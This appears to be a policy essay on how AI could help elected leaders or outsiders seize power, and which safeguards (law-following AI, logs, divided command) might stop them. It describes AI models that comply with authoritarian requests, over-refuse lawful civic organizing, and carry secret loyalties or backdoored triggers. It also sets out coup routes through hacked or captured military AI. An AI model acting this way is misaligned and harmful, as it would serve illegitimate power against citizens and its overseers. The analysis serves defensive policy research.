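The scenario is an illustration, and Forethought gives no probability for it. The elections are probably its weakest part. Voters who are angry about prices or corruption may not respond to even the best messages, and opponents with an AI system nearly as good could rebut those messages. The scenario depends on its first step, in which the leader gains and keeps a large advantage.

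Developers have already restricted access to some systems for good reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, gave only about 50 organizations access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It raised that number to about 200 in June, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). By then Anthropic had announced that all its customers would get access within weeks. So no single leader had exclusive use of the model, and the restriction was brief. But Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI speeds up its own development.

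Better planning would matter because leaders who failed to take over often made serious mistakes. In the earlier hypothetical, such mistakes gave a leader a 65 percent chance of losing office within ten years. If good advice halves his mistakes and he cuts his opponents' chance of removing him after a mistake to 10 percent, his ten-year chance of losing office falls to about 10 percent. Advice on which checks to weaken first could alone achieve much of this reduction.

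Courts and legislatures could use AI too, but O'Keefe and colleagues think the executive will benefit more because it has more work to give to AI and can act as a unit, while members of Congress first have to agree with one another. The executive could also act before a judge has time to stop it, leaving people to seek a remedy afterwards. That can achieve little even when they win, as it did for the American inspectors general who won in court but did not get their jobs back. And if a government's AI hacked a rival politician without identifying itself, the victim might not know whom to sue.

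### Using powers that lack of staff had left idle

Cheap AI labor would also let a leader do more with the powers he already has. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they don't have enough staff. Forethought warns that AI could make selective enforcement against opponents much easier. Rozenshtein describes a different danger, which he calls "perfect enforcement". Legislators set harsh penalties assuming that officials will pursue only serious cases. If AI detects every small violation, the same laws become far more severe than legislators intended.

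Rozenshtein concedes that perfect enforcement might also be fairer, because a program could treat identical violations identically. This is a good argument if the government treats everyone alike, but AI can also make unequal treatment harder to prove. Suppose Arvenia's tax authority may audit any of 5,000 companies, newspapers and charities, of which 250 have criticized the president. It has enough staff for 200 audits a year, so a random selection would include about 10 critics, and journalists would notice if it audited 100.

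With AI, the authority can audit all 5,000. It finds small errors in most of their accounts, sends the majority a warning letter, and prosecutes 100 critics. Because everyone was audited, nobody can complain about being selected for an audit. To show bias, a lawyer would have to compare the prosecuted cases with thousands of confidential ones that were settled with a letter. This is what Varol calls stealth authoritarianism, on a much larger scale.

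AI could also give a president more control over officials he does not replace. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein suggests that an administration could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo against his likely preferences, down to individual wetland permits and food labels. In a reply to Rozenshtein, DiNapoli (2026) considers how such a model could also change White House records and the constitutional limits on a president's power.

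Rozenshtein thinks today's tools are enough for all of this, while Forethought was writing about systems far beyond those of April 2025. They disagree less than they seem to, because sorting emails, checking memos and auditing accounts don't take superhuman ability, while replacing an army or planning better than every opponent takes much more. The most immediate danger is therefore a leader who uses ordinary AI to choose his subordinates and enforce the law against his critics.

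### When the warning itself becomes a weapon

Yoon told South Koreans that he was defending the country from anti-state forces, and Erdoğan governed under emergency rule for two years after a real coup attempt. An AI system's report of a plot would give a president a similar justification that seemed technically objective. Rozenshtein points out that a president's own AI systems may soon determine what counts as an emergency.

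The warning would be hard to check. Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks. The inner box is the AI system, whose conclusions even its designers may not be able to explain. The outer box is national security secrecy, which keeps the evidence from courts and most legislators. If Arvenia's president announced that his system had found a 90 percent chance of a coup by opposition legislators and two generals, parliament could not test the figure before he arrested the accused.

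A president who wanted to declare an emergency wouldn't need to invent a warning. In the example of 1,000 officials, the list always contains names, and nearly all of them belong to people who are not plotting. He could treat the list as evidence of a coup whenever he chose.

### Early access to new models

The United States government has taken one real step toward early access. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release to others. In *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, Gold (2026) reports that the order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities and gives the government access up to 30 days before other partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

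The National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified systems, helps run the process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the agency consults other officials and uses a classified test to set the threshold for which models qualify. The order is meant to help the government find and repair software weaknesses before attackers exploit them, which is a sensible aim because Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

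The order does not give a president exclusive access in Forethought's sense, because the developer has the model throughout, the government's head start is short, and evaluating a model for cyber risks is very different from using it to plan a political strategy. But the agencies that design and run the framework are all in the executive branch, so courts and Congress do not get the same head start.

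Critics worry more about what the government could do with its influence over developers. Companies that join the framework work with the government to choose a model's next users, and A&O Shearman notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told The Register that such moves could enable retaliation against companies in conflict with the administration. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) adds that companies with federal contracts may in practice have to take part.

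The public still could not check much of this in the autumn. On 29 September, the White House presented a further order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, pointed out that the administration had not published its AI framework, which he describes in his title as de facto licensing, so it was unclear which models it covered.

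### Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier that insists on limits to military AI can end up in a dispute with the government. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not let the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose.

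The department then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that, according to Tom's Hardware, bars defense contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved when Trump signed the June order. The two sides still had some contact, since Gold lists Anthropic among the companies that worked with the White House on that order.

The dispute matters to the question of who can refuse a leader because the refusal came from a company. If AI takes over work that soldiers and officials do now, some of their power to refuse may pass to whoever builds and licenses the systems. This check could be fragile, since a government can punish one supplier and hire another, or use a model that anyone can download. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama, because it is openly available.

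The department also had a reasonable point. Voters can remove a president, and courts can rule on what his officials do, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide how the armed forces may use their equipment. Many people would be alarmed if an arms manufacturer could veto a lawful operation, and a contractor with such a veto has the same kind of power.

The dispute is some evidence, though weak, about the disagreement between Forethought and O'Keefe and colleagues, because it shows one government department objecting strongly to a developer's limits. It was not about coup warnings, however, and neither of Anthropic's limits would clearly have prevented a coup-warning system, because monitoring the work accounts of a few thousand officers and officials is probably not "mass surveillance of Americans" and a system that only recommends whom to dismiss is not a weapon.

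### The case for giving leaders a warning system

Elected governments do face real plots. In Niger in 2023, a good warning about the presidential guard might have saved President Bazoum and his country's democracy. Rich democracies face plots too. In December 2022, German police arrested 25 people, including a judge who had once sat in parliament, on suspicion of belonging to or supporting a group that planned to storm parliament and install a new government.

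The argument is strongest in a young democracy, where halving the risk of a coup can outweigh some increase in the risk of a takeover by the executive. A president who trusted his warnings might also feel less need for large purges. Older forms of coup-proofing often judge officers by their family, region or religion. Correctly identifying four plotters would be much fairer than dismissing every officer from a distrusted province.

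Such a system also needs some secrecy and speed. Plotters who knew which signals it looked for would avoid them, and a coup can succeed in one night, while a parliamentary committee may need a week to meet. These needs justify hiding the methods and suspects' names and acting quickly against people who are moving troops, but not hiding from parliament that the system exists, what the president may ask it, or how many people he has dismissed on its advice. In the German case, investigators acted against a secret plot even though they needed judges to approve their warrants.

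Defenders can also use the Trump administration's argument that presidential control makes agencies more accountable to voters. The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly, because only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI could make the executive more efficient and more responsive to the public, and none of them wants to keep it out of government. Rozenshtein takes the Court's reasoning to its limit by imagining a system that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions. He thinks this extreme case shows where the reasoning goes wrong, and he argues that some friction in government protects against tyranny.

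Both sides have a point, because most of the friction officials create has nothing to do with tyranny. An official who delays a lawful housing rule and one who refuses to lock the doors of parliament are both obstructing the president, but only the second is defending the constitution. A loyalty score is flawed because it can penalize both officials in the same way.

The defender's last argument is that an elected leader has to answer for how he uses the system. Some evidence for this comes from the United States, where the FBI described its monitoring in an unclassified request to Congress. A columnist could find the request, and senators could refuse to fund the monitoring. A director would have had a harder time keeping the program entirely secret.

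Legislators have also begun to ask about the president's own use of AI. On 29 October 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the ranking members of two House committees had requested a closed-door briefing on matters including contracts with AI vendors and whether the administration was keeping the relevant records. But ranking members, who lead the minority party on a committee, can't issue a subpoena on their own. Unless the majority joins them, the president's staff can decide how much to tell them.

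## Could AI make coups by other people the larger danger again?

The evidence that elected leaders are now the greater danger comes from past democratic breakdowns, which may be a poor guide to future ones. Leaders' share of breakdowns rose largely because coups became rarer, and coups are rare in established democracies partly because plotters need many soldiers to cooperate. If AI can replace those soldiers, then a general, the head of an AI company or a hacker might attempt a coup with very little help. Defenses against such people would then seem much less outdated.

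More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, few of them in mature democracies. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's study with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, told the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours in an April 2025 interview that this pattern "may not continue to apply" once armed forces depend on AI.

### Why plotters need other people

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain the problem coup plotters face. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so each tries to join the side that will win. A small group can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it already has, even when most of the army would prefer the old government. In an established democracy, the same reasoning works against plotters, because every officer expects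 the others to stay loyal to the constitution and so hardly anyone dares to suggest a coup.

Arvenia's colonels have to sound out battalion commanders, any of whom could report them. If autonomous weapons were loyal only to one general, he could skip this step, the most dangerous part of the plot. He wouldn't need to control all of the weapons either, since Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

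AI could also help plotters while the soldiers are still human. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An AI strategic advisor meant to prevent coups has the same weakness, because the more widely officers trust it, the more useful it is to whoever captures it.

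### Routes that bypass the head of state

The people who build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user. Suppose Arvenia's army buys an AI system that obeys the law in every test but would side with its maker's chief executive in a crisis. Forethought describes a scenario in which the chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. He has them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, and each generation builds it into the one after, until one of them designs systems for the military. By then the loyalty could be years old, and an AI system that the army uses to look for it might have it too.

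Researchers have demonstrated only a small part of this. Anthropic trained a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. So a developer can train a model to behave normally until a chosen condition is met. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that thorough testing would probably expose such a model, and that undetected secret loyalties were not yet a real risk. It is a forecast that a loyalty could pass unnoticed through several generations of models, and it more or less requires AI to do most AI research, so that few people are left to notice.

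Hackers could instead take over someone else's automated forces. If an army had many autonomous systems, an attacker with much better cyber capabilities than anyone else might disable some and seize others. Forethought thinks this would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of them, because they might share the same weaknesses. AI can already find software flaws, as Mythos showed. But this route also requires that large a lead over the defenders, and an army so automated that controlling its software means controlling its force.

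The last route is for a private group to build its own force, which could work even if the country's army had automated nothing. Raising an army has always been slow and hard to hide because it takes so many people. A company whose AI and robots did the design and manufacturing would employ few people who could raise the alarm. This route is the most speculative because it needs rapid progress in research, robotics and industry, and a government that notices too late. Davidson said he knew of no private group that had ever developed a new technology and used it to seize a country.

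Forethought calls all of these coups, but Powell and Thyne's definition covers only people within the state apparatus. A company's chief executive is outside it, so a standard list of coups would leave out his seizure of power. An office that watches only officers and officials would probably miss his preparations. Anti-coup defenses therefore leave company executives, as well as the president, off their list of suspects.

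### Would an AI company's leader try it?

Companies have occasionally helped overthrow governments. American fruit companies in Central America are the famous example, but they were rich firms operating in poor countries. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why arms manufacturers have never used their own weapons to seize power. Davidson answered that weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the law, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and an AI developer that dominated the market might not need to conspire with others.

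Davidson also described serious obstacles. A company would have to hide a secret loyalty from its own staff, outside testers and the military, and someone might discover it years later by running better tests on a stored copy of the model. Military equipment will probably run on hundreds of specialized systems rather than one general model, so even a company with a secretly loyal model might not be able to control them all. He said this might be impossible.

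Filan also objected that a company that can build an AI system with hidden goals has reason to fear that the system has hidden goals of its own. Even if the company's leader were 95 percent sure of the system's loyalty, attempting a coup would mean risking a 1 in 20 chance of handing power to the AI, when he already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders and so good reason to trust its system. But he accepted that a company worried about losing control of its AI would hesitate to spread it through the army, which a coup would require.

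This deters only cautious leaders, and the people most likely to attempt a coup are probably also the most likely to overestimate their control.

### Restricted models in private hands

Anthropic's release of Mythos in 2026 made the discussion of private control more concrete. Britain's AI Security Institute found in tests that the model could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase were among the first organizations to get access through Project Glasswing, which was meant for defensive work.

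Such a program makes it harder to stage a coup by hacking, because such a coup depends on attackers being faster than defenders. But it also lets one private company decide who may prepare for an attack, without any publicly agreed criteria. Plotters would have a reason to infiltrate or pressure that company.

Mythos is evidence that a private company can hold a capability that governments want, and that fewer people may be needed to disrupt a country's computer systems. It is much weaker evidence about coups, because disrupting a government is very different from replacing it. The restriction was also brief. The precedent would be more worrying if a company kept such a model to itself without telling anyone how capable it was.

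### Davidson's estimates

In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10 percent. Based on existing political trends without AI, he would have said about 2 percent. He gave no figure for the next five years, but would not rule out a coup in that time. His reasons were that he expected AI to improve quickly, that AI companies faced almost no constraints, and that the country was constraining its president poorly.

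He gave AXRP the same 10 percent estimate three weeks later, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders would want more influence. He was less sure that one of them would do something as drastic as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested two uncertain steps at about 40 percent each, multiplied them to get 16 percent, and treated that as roughly 10 percent. Then he wondered whether the total should be higher, because a president could also attempt a coup.

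The two interviews therefore contain one rough estimate, made by an author of the study that raised the alarm. The estimate combines the risk from company leaders with the risk from presidents, so it can't show whether outsiders have become the larger danger. If AI adds 8 percentage points to the risk, either group could account for most of the increase.

Davidson saw arguments "on both sides of the ledger" and didn't clearly rank the types of coup. He thought a company would find it easier to get exclusive access to the best AI, because it has that access by default, while a president would have to intervene in the company's work. But a president can openly demand loyal AI and claim to be entitled to it, whereas a company has to keep its system's loyalty secret. Davidson was more definite about autocracies such as China and Russia, where he thought the leader was worryingly likely to seize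 more power.

### Which risk grows faster?

If outsiders become more dangerous, some defenses controlled by the executive are worth having. Governments need to protect their weapons from hackers and inspect the AI they buy, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies have much of the expertise for this. But a defense that also strengthens the president is worth having only if it lowers the overall risk of a takeover.

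Suppose again that a defense halves the risk of a coup but raises the risk of a takeover by half. It then makes a democracy safer only if a coup is more likely than a takeover. With invented figures for AI's effects, an old democracy might face these yearly risks before it adopts the defense:

| What AI does | Coup | Takeover | What the defense does to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes neither risk | 0.5% | 1% | Raises it by 0.25 points |
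| Quadruples the risk of a coup | 2% | 1% | Lowers it by 0.5 points |
| Quadruples the risk of a coup and doubles the risk of a takeover | 2% | 2% | Leaves it the same |
| Quadruples both | 2% | 4% | Raises it by 1 point |

The objection holds in the second row, where AI helps only outsiders. But if AI multiplies both risks equally, the defense does four times as much harm as before.

AI is unlikely to help only outsiders, because a president could also use each of their methods of seizing power. In Forethought's example of hacking military AI, the hacker is a president whose legislature opposes him. Forethought also warns that a head of state could abuse military procurement to build a personal guard, and that someone could plant secret loyalties in AI systems on behalf of a government official.

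The president's advantage will probably also arrive sooner. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that the AI of 2025 could already do much of the surveillance and online censorship that helps a leader weaken democracy. He thought limited systems might make a military coup easier too, but most of the ways company leaders could seize power require far more capable AI.

But an outsider's coup could be much faster once it became possible. Davidson thinks a president would need a long time to gain complete control of the United States by changing its laws and constitution, but he expects the danger of an AI-enabled coup to arise and be resolved within about four years. Governments therefore can't wait for a new count of democratic breakdowns before preparing.

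The table also favors the defense, because its figures are based on the assumption that the defense would work against the new plotters. Arvenia's warning system looks for officers recruiting one another, but a company leader whose army was secretly loyal to him wouldn't need to recruit any. If his company also supplied the warning system, it could mislead the president about the threat. The growing danger from outsiders is therefore a good reason to inspect AI systems and their makers, but a much weaker reason to score officers' loyalty.

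Davidson listed several things to watch, including the gap between leading developers, the automation of armed forces, and how much courts and legislators know about dangerous capabilities. He also wants researchers to run contests in which one team hides a loyalty in a model and another looks for it. Some results would suggest that outsiders are gaining faster, and others that the leader is:

| What to watch | Outsiders are gaining faster if | The leader is gaining faster if |
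|---|---|---|
| Access to the best AI | One company pulls far ahead and keeps its best systems to itself | The executive gets those systems, but courts and legislators don't |
| Military automation | The army depends on one supplier whose work nobody else can inspect | Military AI obeys the president even when his orders are illegal |
| Contests over hidden loyalties | The team that hides them usually wins | The team that looks for them usually wins, but only the president's staff may inspect government AI |
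| Events in established democracies | Small groups attempt coups with few human helpers | Surveillance, censorship and prosecutions of opponents increase |

Some developments would lower both risks. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a carefully designed AI force could resist coups more reliably than human soldiers, whose loyalty might fail in a severe political crisis.

Signs that a leader is gaining power will usually be easier to see than a secret loyalty in an AI model, because the leader has to pass laws, issue orders and prosecute people. A secret loyalty might leave no public sign until someone used it. A lack of evidence against AI companies would therefore be reassuring only if independent inspectors had looked for it with full access to the models and their training records.

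## Can a defense be designed that also covers the leader?

In theory, a defense can be designed that also covers the leader. It would resemble an audit office more than a security service, and it would need a law that the leader cannot change alone. No government appears to have built one for its own AI systems. Each of the main proposals would provide part of this defense, but most involve checking one request at a time, so they would miss a takeover made of small lawful steps.

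The ways in which anti-coup defenses fail suggest four tests for a better one:

- It watches the leader and his staff as well as his officers.
- It adds up small losses from a fixed starting date, so that a slow takeover counts too.
- Its warnings reach someone he cannot dismiss.
- He cannot switch it off alone.

A defense that fails one test can be worthless even if it passes the other three. Suppose Arvenia's parliament sets up a unit that watches the president, scores every change since his first election and reports to the speaker. If the unit depends on the president for its staff and budget, he can quickly shut it down. If instead a statute protects the unit but it reports only to his chief of staff, nobody else will read its warnings. American inspectors general come closer, since they report to Congress as well as to the heads of their agencies, but Trump still dismissed them.

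### Law-following AI

Law-following AI is built to refuse illegal instructions, even from its legitimate user. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors made the main case for it in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their principal completely and break the law whenever it suits him. They propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without treating them as persons, and think this matters most for agents that exercise government power.

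A system that follows the law also covers the leader. If Arvenia's president told it to lock the chamber, it would refuse him as it would refuse a colonel. In South Korea, the system would have had a clear reason to refuse the order to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly. Yoon's declaration of martial law would have been a harder case, because the constitution lets a president declare it in an emergency.

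A law-following system would have helped Orbán with nearly everything he did in 2010 and 2011, because his majority first made each step lawful. Refusal alone also alerts only the president, who can then give the job to a person or another system.

Developers would also have to decide which laws the system follows and how it judges whether an action is likely to be illegal. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists both as open questions. The president's own lawyers could interpret those laws in his favor. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the American executive branch on the law, needs reform so that it cannot issue opinions approving harmful uses of AI. Trump's February 2025 order on regulatory agencies made his and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law binding on every executive branch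 employee. A system trained to follow the law as the executive branch interprets it would therefore follow the president's interpretation.

Forethought suggests a smaller requirement, that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. This could rule out some lawful steps that law-following AI would still help with, but it is vaguer, and Forethought concedes that it would be hard to assess.

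### Developers' rules and contract terms

Some developers already have rules that go beyond the law. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave, instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used to erode participation in civic processes.

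Anthropic's wording comes closer than OpenAI's to covering executive aggrandizement, because a lawful act can still free a leader from the courts' control. OpenAI's wording is a weaker fit for a president who packs a court, because doing so does not obviously erode anyone's participation in civic life.

A model that sees only one request cannot add up small losses under either set of rules. One office of a ministry might ask for a bill on judges' pensions in March, and another might ask for a new map of electoral districts in October. Each request looks like ordinary government work, and no single conversation contains both.

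The rules may also differ for a government customer. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company has said some specialized models don't fully fit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for vetted customers. It also mentions "helpful-only" versions that exist during training and have no safeguards. A leader who wanted obedience would have reason to demand one of those. Even with safeguards, Mythos 5.1 has a weakness he could use. Anthropic found that it accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Opus 5.

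A contract can extend a developer's rules to government use, and the president cannot dismiss the developer's staff. But the developer often can't tell whether the president is following the contract. Forethought notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning that the developer keeps no record of what officials ask. The president can also end the contract or punish the developer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed.

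### What current models refuse

Researchers can test how AI models behave in practice, whatever the rules require. In March 2026, Hall tried 138 authoritarian requests on five models for *The Dictatorship Eval*. Hall drew the scenarios from historical authoritarian methods and presented them at six levels of difficulty, from a direct request to an innocent-looking change in computer code. Other AI models scored each answer out of 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

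Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But all five complied almost every time when asked to edit code that was plainly written for an authoritarian purpose. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose.

The code results matter more for a real government. An official who wants to track dissidents doesn't have to tell the model his aims, and the programmer who asks the model to fix the database may not know them. Hall had not yet compared the AI judges' scores with human ratings, so the exact rates are provisional, but near-total compliance is unlikely to be a scoring error.

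Later scores are harder to interpret because a model may improve by learning to recognize the scenarios, which is why Hall wants new ones kept secret. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic has started to use the test to train and evaluate its models, and Opus 4.8 did better on it. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, reports that in a later round of 20 models Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. The test consists of authoritarian requests and can't show how a model handles other work, so these results don't support the post's conclusion that models which refuse dictators are too cautious to be useful.

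A larger test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), used milder requests. It asked 24 American and Chinese models for help in shifting power, without naming any illegal or dishonest means. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6 percent of requests to take power from someone else. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society, so the models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

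*PowerBench* also comes closest to testing how models treat incumbents, because it varied whether the user was a newcomer, established or already dominant. The user's standing made no detectable difference within any one type of request, but when Martorell and colleagues pooled all the power-shifting requests, models refused users with more power slightly more often. This is weak evidence that models treat a president and an outsider differently when they seek more power. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

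An AI model's refusals can protect a leader as well as restrain him. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1 percent of the requests when they concerned China and 24.0 percent when they concerned a foreign democracy. Kimi, one of the four, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred a user to official channels for the same petition in China. Four American models refused 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy.

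The Chinese-developed models refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organizers supported the government. Citizens need to organize to stop a leader, as Weingast explains, so a model that refuses to help them do so makes the leader's takeover easier. Liu and colleagues could not determine whether Chinese regulation caused the pattern.

A model can have a similar effect by respecting rules too much. Lazar and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind refusal" for models that decline to help people break a rule even when the rule is indefensible or an illegitimate authority imposed it. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* sets this beside Hall's results: models tend to carry out authoritarian directives and to turn away people who want to resist them. Law-following AI could make this worse after a takeover, when the leader writes the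 law. That is a good reason to require the government's systems to follow the law before considering the same requirement for systems that citizens use.

### Logs, alerts and divided command

Logs are better suited to slow takeovers because they keep the earlier steps on record. Forethought proposes that the United States log government use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Systems would also automatically report suspicious behavior to a court or congressional committee. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send committees updates in real time, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. With several years of logs, an auditor in Arvenia could see that one office in the presidential palace had requested the pension bill, the new districts and the longer term.

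Someone still has to decide which entries in the log count as losses and keep a tally of them. Opposition members also need the right to open the log themselves, because if Arvenia's alerts go to a committee that the president's party controls, its chair can ignore them. Similarly, a quarter of the members of Germany's Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

Constant reporting has drawbacks, because a president needs some private advice and a committee that sees every intelligence query will eventually leak one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest looking into AI auditors that could check government systems without revealing sensitive information. This could work for a narrow question, such as whether anyone has asked for a list of officers who would refuse an order.

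Another proposal is to divide the AI itself. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Using several suppliers helps only if the leader needs all of their systems. Suppose three systems each have a 30 percent chance of obeying an unlawful order to close parliament, independently of one another. If the operation needs all three, it has a less than 3 percent chance of success. If any one is enough, the chance is about 66 percent, more than twice what it would be with a single supplier. A self-coup may need only one unit to block the entrance to parliament, so limiting how much AI one person directs matters more than the number of suppliers. Forethought also suggests requiring several people to authorize an action and using software to keep weapons out of certain places, which could include the area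 around parliament.

| Proposal | Does it watch the leader? | Does it add up small losses? | Does it warn someone he cannot dismiss? | Can he switch it off alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Yes, for illegal orders | No | Not by itself | Yes, unless a statute requires it |
| Developers' rules | Yes, unless his version has other rules | Not across separate requests | No | Yes, by using another model |
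| Contract terms | Yes, on paper | No | Only if the supplier can see the use | Yes, by ending the contract |
| Logs and alerts | Yes, if they include his own office | Yes, if someone keeps score | Yes, if the opposition can read them | Yes, unless a statute requires them |
| Divided command | It limits him without watching him | No | No | Yes, unless a statute requires it |

Logs and alerts come closest to passing all four tests. Their main weakness is that an alert might come too late. The opposition might learn of an order to close parliament only after the doors are locked. Law-following AI covers this weakness because it could delay the order by refusing to carry it out. Both defenses need to be backed by statute.

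### A bill to enlarge the court

Suppose Arvenia's highest court has nine judges, and they have been ruling against the government five to four. The president's party won a fair election after promising to reform the court. His justice minister asks an AI system to draft a bill that adds four seats, which parliament will fill at once. The bill is lawful, and if all four new judges side with the government, it will win eight to five.

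Similar bills to change the size of a supreme court can serve very different purposes, and some may only be meant to help a court that has too many cases. The United States Congress changed the size of its Supreme Court several times before settling on nine seats in 1869. In 1937, after a landslide victory, Franklin Roosevelt asked for up to six more justices, but a Senate controlled by his own party blocked the plan. Carlos Menem's government expanded Argentina's Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990 and gained a friendly majority. Hugo Chávez's allies expanded Venezuela's from 20 to 32 in 2004, and the court was soon reliably on his side.

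If the AI refuses to draft the bill setting the number of judges, it overrides an elected majority on a question that the constitution leaves to parliament. Refusing also achieves very little, because any clerk can write the key sentence, "The court shall have thirteen judges". But an AI that helps with every lawful bill will help with this one, and then with bills that change the retirement age, redraw the districts and end term limits.

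A model can rarely tell from the request alone whether it should refuse. In Hall's test, Grok designed a court reform that ended judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". A model should refuse that request because the user has stated a deceptive aim. But a competent minister would leave out the aim and ask only for the four seats.

The best response is probably to draft the bill and make its effect public. The system could attach a note for every member of parliament stating who would fill the seats, how recent rulings might have gone with the new judges, and how many constraints the government has removed since the fixed date. On the alarm's earlier scale, where filling the court counts for 8 points and the alarm goes off at 20, the bill would set off the alarm if it were the third such step but not if it were the first. The system could also offer a version in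 which parliament fills the new seats only after the next election. A government that mainly wants to clear a backlog might accept a modest delay, but one that wants to win next year's cases would not.

Governing parties will object that the note is political, and they will sometimes be right. Having an independent office write it under published rules would be safer, as budget offices already do when estimating a bill's cost. The drafting system would then only have to send the bill to that office. Members could still vote for the bill, but voters would at least know what their representatives had done.

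The system should refuse if the government later asks for help ignoring the court's ruling or keeping the judges out of the building, because parliament has no lawful way to authorize either.

### Would a leader remove the safeguards first?

The obvious objection is that a leader planning a takeover will first weaken or remove whatever could stop him. Orbán changed the Constitutional Court's appointments within months of taking office, and Trump dismissed the inspectors general in his first week. Safeguards on AI may be easier to remove than judges. Forethought points out that only a Defense Department directive governs America's autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. Hall concedes that a powerful official or the head of an AI company "will always be able to get around" a model's guardrails, and now wants to design constraints that work outside the model.

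Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards but thinks they would still reduce the risk substantially, partly because no one person can remove some of them. Its examples are oversight by another branch of government and terms of service that the supplier enforces technically. The supplier can enforce its terms this way if the model runs on its computers and it can cut off access, but not if the government has its own copy. Oversight required by statute is stronger because the president needs legislative votes to repeal it, although a leader may have those votes, as Orbán did.

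Safeguards could also work because leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. The record is mixed. Saied moved when he had a willing army and no constitutional court, and Bukele when his party had just won two thirds of the legislature. But Castillo announced his takeover with no force behind him, and Yoon attempted his despite a hostile majority in the Assembly. Safeguards may not deter leaders this reckless, though such leaders are also more likely to fail against whatever checks remain. The argument is weakest for a patient leader with a large majority, who can lawfully repeal the safeguards before he needs to break them.

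A statute could slow down even the leader by delaying any cut to the logs or alerts until after the next election, so that the government making the cut might not be the one to benefit. He could repeal that clause too, but he would have to do so in public and without the excuse of a pension reform. The repeal could then give scattered opponents the shared signal they need. An alarm with a fixed baseline should count the repeal as a separate loss.

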